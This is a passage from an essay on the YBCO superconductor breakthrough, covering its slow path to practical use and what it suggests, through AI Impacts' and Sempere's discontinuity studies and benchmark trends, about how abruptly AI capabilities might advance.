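Chu said in 2026 that the boiling point of nitrogen was "the holy grail then". In July 1987 US President Ronald Reagan spoke at a federal conference on commercial uses of superconductors and announced an eleven-point programme to speed them to market. Enthusiasts expected power lines without losses, levitating trains and cheaper medical scanners. Some of these are still discussed as future benefits. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, lists lossless transmission and simpler magnetic resonance imaging among the benefits a room-temperature superconductor would bring.

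The main difficulty was making cuprates into wire. They are ceramics and crack when bent, and current passes poorly from one crystal grain to the next. Physicists at IBM found in 1988 that a misalignment of ten to fifteen degrees between neighbouring grains of YBCO cuts the current roughly tenfold. Manufacturers therefore have to align the grains along the whole length of a conductor. The first commercial wires, in the 1990s, consisted of a bismuth cuprate inside silver, which made them expensive. Later ones carry a film of YBCO or a close relative, one or two thousandths of a millimetre thick, on a metal tape with coatings that align the crystals. The tape bends well enough, but long, uniform lengths are slow to produce, and cost has kept it out of most uses where copper or an older superconductor will do.

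Superconducting power cables have stayed short. The Long Island Power Authority connected a 600-metre cable to its grid in 2008, the German city of Essen got a one-kilometre cable in 2014, and a 1.2-kilometre cable went into service in Shanghai in December 2021. They are useful where a city needs more power through a narrow duct, since they carry several times as much current as copper cables of the same width. Over long distances they have to compete with ordinary high-voltage lines, which need no refrigeration and lose only a few per cent of the power they carry.

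Hospital scanners still mostly use niobium–titanium, which superconducts below about 10 K. Researchers had already found a higher critical temperature in niobium nitride by 1941. But niobium–titanium is ductile enough to draw into kilometres of cheap wire, which matters more for most magnets than a high critical temperature. The mercury cuprate has held the record for critical temperature at normal pressure since 1993, but it has not become a commercial wire.

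Fusion reactors are the most promising large-scale use of cuprates. They confine hot gas with magnetic fields, and the fusion output from a given volume rises with roughly the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field multiplies the output by about sixteen. In September 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet that reached 20 tesla with 267 kilometres of cuprate tape. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, uses niobium–tin for its strongest magnets, which reach about 12 to 13 tesla.

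The 2021 magnet ran at 20 K, cooled by helium. In a strong magnetic field, YBCO tape carries far less current at 77 K than at 20 K, so the designers gave up the nitrogen cooling that had caused much of the excitement in 1987. They chose YBCO because it still carries large currents in fields where the niobium compounds stop superconducting. In January 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that it had installed the first of 18 such magnets in SPARC, its demonstration reactor near Boston.

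## What can the case tell us about an AI takeoff?

AI Impacts collected cases like YBCO to build a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new one. The share of past trends that jumped gives a starting probability for AI, and evidence about AI itself then raises or lowers it. AI Impacts also wanted to know what circumstances produce jumps, so that people could check whether AI's circumstances are similar. YBCO hardly matters as one more case to count, but it is more interesting as an example of how a jump comes about.

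### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Ten events produced large and robust jumps. The last column shows each jump divided by the length of the trend before it.

| Event | Measure | Jump (years) | Jump ÷ length of earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | 1.4 |
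| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 1.9 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,085 | 139 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 1.7 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 5.2 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | 1.3 |
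| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | 6.0 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | 64 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 1.9 |

In years, YBCO's jump is the second smallest of the ten.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% a year per trend, or roughly 1% a decade. Yet they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average, because a single jump can equal centuries of ordinary gains.

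For AI, the 14% may be a better guide than the yearly figure. Many of the trends describe slow technologies, and a field that progresses as much in ten years as shipbuilding did in two centuries has probably had more than ten years' worth of chances to jump. The yearly figure also depends on the method of averaging. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only 0.02%, because a few trends run for thousands of years with hardly any data.

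None of these numbers is a fair estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases. The group looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous, asked the public for more, and describes the result as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The share of trends that jumped was 32% in this sample and should be lower among all trends, so 32% is a rough upper bound. Nobody knows how much lower the true share is, and the group followed some trends only for short periods, so it may have missed jumps outside them.

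YBCO's own classification makes little difference here. If one reclassifies it as a moderate jump, as an exponential trend would require, 32% becomes 29%.

### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere met the same problem when he studied the ship *Great Eastern* for *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Someone had suggested the ship because it was surprising, so he could learn little from it about how often discontinuities happen. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he therefore took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that had not been compiled with discontinuities in mind. He read about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one.

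Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust jump. That would be 8% of technologies, which he rounded to about 10%. Leaving out printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, so a technology picked at random has about a 0.1% chance.

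This matches AI Impacts' yearly figure but doesn't strongly confirm it. A sample chosen for its jumps should give a higher rate than a neutral one. AI Impacts also counted trends rather than technologies, and one technology can have many trends. Sempere relied on quick judgements, whereas AI Impacts took measurements. His *Added techprior database* (2020), for example, counts aviation as a big discontinuity based on the judgement, which may be true, that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them".

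An AI Impacts researcher replied under the post that the percentages apply to different stages of a selection process. AI Impacts started with technologies that somebody suspected had jumped, dropped those that looked unpromising after a little research, and measured the rest. Its 32% is the share of measured trends that had a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would have looked promising enough to measure. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, close to his own estimate.

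The researcher still suspected that 10% was too high, because some of the 50 entries are as broad as robotics, and a broad field will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. To check, Sempere split his list and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. This result doesn't support the suspicion, though a sample of 50 technologies provides only weak evidence.

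Sempere then raises the 10% to 30% to adjust for AI. This moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, so he in effect treats what he knows about AI as nearly four times as likely if AI is the kind of technology that jumps as it would be otherwise. He admits that he has no principled way to derive this adjustment. His only stated evidence is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was "maybe" a discontinuity, which commenters disputed. OpenAI had already found that language models improve predictably with scale, and GPT-3 continued that pattern.

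### What kind of trend is it?

Grace found that some kinds of measure jump much more often than others. Sizes and other features of products, such as the height of buildings, had 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more per trend. The eight technical trends, which include superconducting temperature, had eight such discontinuities, or one per trend. Four of the eight were in superconducting temperature. Only two of the eight, YBCO and nuclear weapons, were robust.

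Most AI benchmarks belong in neither group. They are closer to what AI Impacts calls performance proxies, which roughly measure what people are trying to achieve, such as the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day. The six product trends of this kind had two discontinuities in total, neither large. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that 32% is too high a starting point for AI benchmarks and that YBCO comes from a less relevant part of the collection.

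Superconductors are quite typical of the trends that did jump. According to a recalculation, YBCO's 58 K jump makes up 40% of the total rise in superconducting temperature at normal pressure from 1911 to 2026. The average share for trends with at least one large, robust jump is 38%.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this relationship is real, a jump in AI would be a sign of more fast progress to come. She calls it a quick observation that needs checking. The superconductor trend is one reason to check it, because it is doubtful that progress was faster after YBCO.

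### Is AI like superconductivity?

The comparison appeals to people who think AI is missing an idea. The cuprates came from a class of materials that most of the field had ignored, and they surprised most experts. Someone who extrapolates AI benchmarks today could be making the same mistake as a metallurgist in 1985 who knew the old materials well but could not have foreseen the new ones from a chart of past temperature records.

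AI Impacts considers a similar argument in its page on the likelihood of jumps near human-level AI, that intelligence might rest on one simple algorithm which researchers could find in a single step. It thinks the argument is weak because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple innovations also turned out to cause jumps. YBCO is slight evidence for the second condition, since the step from LBCO essentially changed one element.

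But the idea came before the jump. Bednorz and Müller's idea raised the record by about 12 K, which was not clearly off the old trend. The 58 K jump came a year later, when other people searched related materials. The first result was a warning, but hardly anyone noticed it for most of 1986. If AI followed this pattern, the first result from a new method might look like a modest improvement, and people would need to pay attention before the method broke any trend.

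The usual objection to applying this case to AI is that critical temperature is a single property of a single compound, so one sample is enough to set the record. The performance of an AI system depends on data, hardware, training methods and much else, so an improvement in one part should raise overall performance only a little. Grace finds this intuitive but notes that it fits her data poorly, because the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. Particle accelerators, for instance, improved smoothly. The fact that critical temperature is a physical measure therefore does not by itself explain why it jumped.

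A related difference is that a compound has a first sample, and AI may have no equivalent.​

Korzekwa, who has directed AI Impacts, accepts that the group's cases rely heavily on discrete inventions, and that there may never be a clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. In a reply included in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace says that by a discontinuity she means one system doing much better than the system before it, not a sudden change while a single system is in training. YBCO and LBCO fit that definition well, and so do AI models if developers release them one at a time rather than updating them continuously.

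Investment is another difference. Few people were looking for superconducting oxides in 1985, whereas many well-funded companies are trying to improve AI. Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more direct effort into improving them. The cuprates are mixed evidence. The neglect of oxides explains why nobody had found LBCO earlier, but the larger step came when several groups were already competing, so large jumps can apparently still happen soon after many researchers enter a new area.

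AI Impacts also argues that measures of economic value should move more smoothly than technical ones. If crossing a threshold would bring a large reward, people will spend more to cross it, until the cost uses up much of the gain. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. Superconductors fit this pattern too, since the record temperature passed the boiling point of nitrogen in one step while practical uses took decades. On the same page, AI Impacts lists the superconductor jump among those that do not seem "very important".

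The group was not convinced by any argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, though it regards the question as open. When it wrote this, it had verified only about five jumps equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress, and it called the base rate "extremely low". By 2020 Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. That should raise the starting probability of a jump in AI, but it doesn't affect the objections to the individual arguments.

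### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question in 2021. Christiano expects new technologies to start as poor prototypes and to matter only after a lot of further work. He argues that the larger the rewards, the more people will already be looking, so a small idea is unlikely to transform a big industry such as machine learning. Yudkowsky agrees that progress often takes a lot of work, but he thinks a few dozen good researchers are sometimes enough, and that a powerful invention need not have predecessors that could do much of what it does.

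Either Christiano or Yudkowsky could cite the cuprates in support of his view. Christiano could point out that LBCO was the poor prototype, that it came from a neglected corner of physics, and that the industry people expected was slow to arrive. Yudkowsky could point out that a handful of people in modest laboratories quadrupled a record that a whole field had failed to move for 13 years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are really disagreements about the history of technology. That seems right for this part of the dispute but not for all of it, because Yudkowsky's side also thinks that general intelligence is a special case, for which the record of other inventions is very weak evidence.

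The cuprates are more informative about whether a jump gives one party a lasting lead. In his study of the *Great Eastern*, Sempere counted 41 years until somebody built a longer ship. The same measure gives about one year for YBCO, and rival laboratories had the recipe within weeks. A jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate therefore did not put anyone even two years ahead of their competitors. An AI developer might protect a discovery better, particularly if copying it took a great deal of computing power.

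### Why "years of progress" transfers badly

AI Impacts' thresholds of 10 and 100 years suit technologies with long histories. For a straight-line trend, the size of a jump relative to the trend before it is

jump / length of trend = gain / total earlier gain − wait / length of trend

The YBCO discontinuity, measured in years, was 58/30.85 − 1/75.18 = 1.87 times the length of the trend before it. YBCO added almost twice as much progress as the whole period from 1911 to 1986. A jump of the same relative size on a five-year AI trend would be a discontinuity of 1.87 × 5, or about nine years, which is too small to count even as moderate.

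The same is true of five of the ten cases in the table. On a five-year trend, a jump needs a ratio of 2 to equal ten years of progress, and theirs are lower. It needs a ratio of 20 to equal 100 years, and only the two telegraph cables and the missile exceed that.

The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an older model in use by September.

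Two scores are not enough to apply the method, because it needs a trend before the new record. Anthropic published both scores in November, so the date of the 21% is an assumption. If it was the record in September, a linear trend gives an earlier rate of 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise to 41.3% is then about twelve months of progress in two, a discontinuity of ten months. An exponential trend gives a discontinuity of between one and two months. Any intermediate record would change both estimates, and three points are too few to determine which trend is right.

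No score on this index could have counted as a moderate discontinuity, which requires ten years of progress at once. Even a jump from 21% to 100% would have equaled less than four years of progress at the earlier rate. A year-old test with a maximum score of 100% can't show a jump that large, however abrupt the change.

Fast exponential trends have the opposite problem, because a ten-year jump is possible in principle but absurdly large. The research group METR measures AI models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete half the time. In March 2025 it found that that time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten years at that pace is about 17 doublings, so a model that handled one-hour tasks would have to be followed directly by one that handled tasks of about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated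 that a secret trillion-dollar project, at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, would have been just under four years ahead of the trend in computing power.

This also weakens the older evidence that AI progress is smooth. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. That trend is long enough for a fair test, and the largest departure Grace mentions is about four years, in 2008. AI Impacts also found no ten-year discontinuity from AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. But the trend before AlexNet covered only about two years, and AlexNet was a few years ahead of it. Relative to the length of the earlier trend, that jump is comparable to YBCO's.

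More recently, METR thought that its trend might have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in December 2025 that the best scores on its combined index of capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Neither result is a jump in AI Impacts' sense, but a takeoff could happen without one. AI Impacts argues that if AI helps to improve AI, each step might be only a little faster than the last, and the result could still look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.
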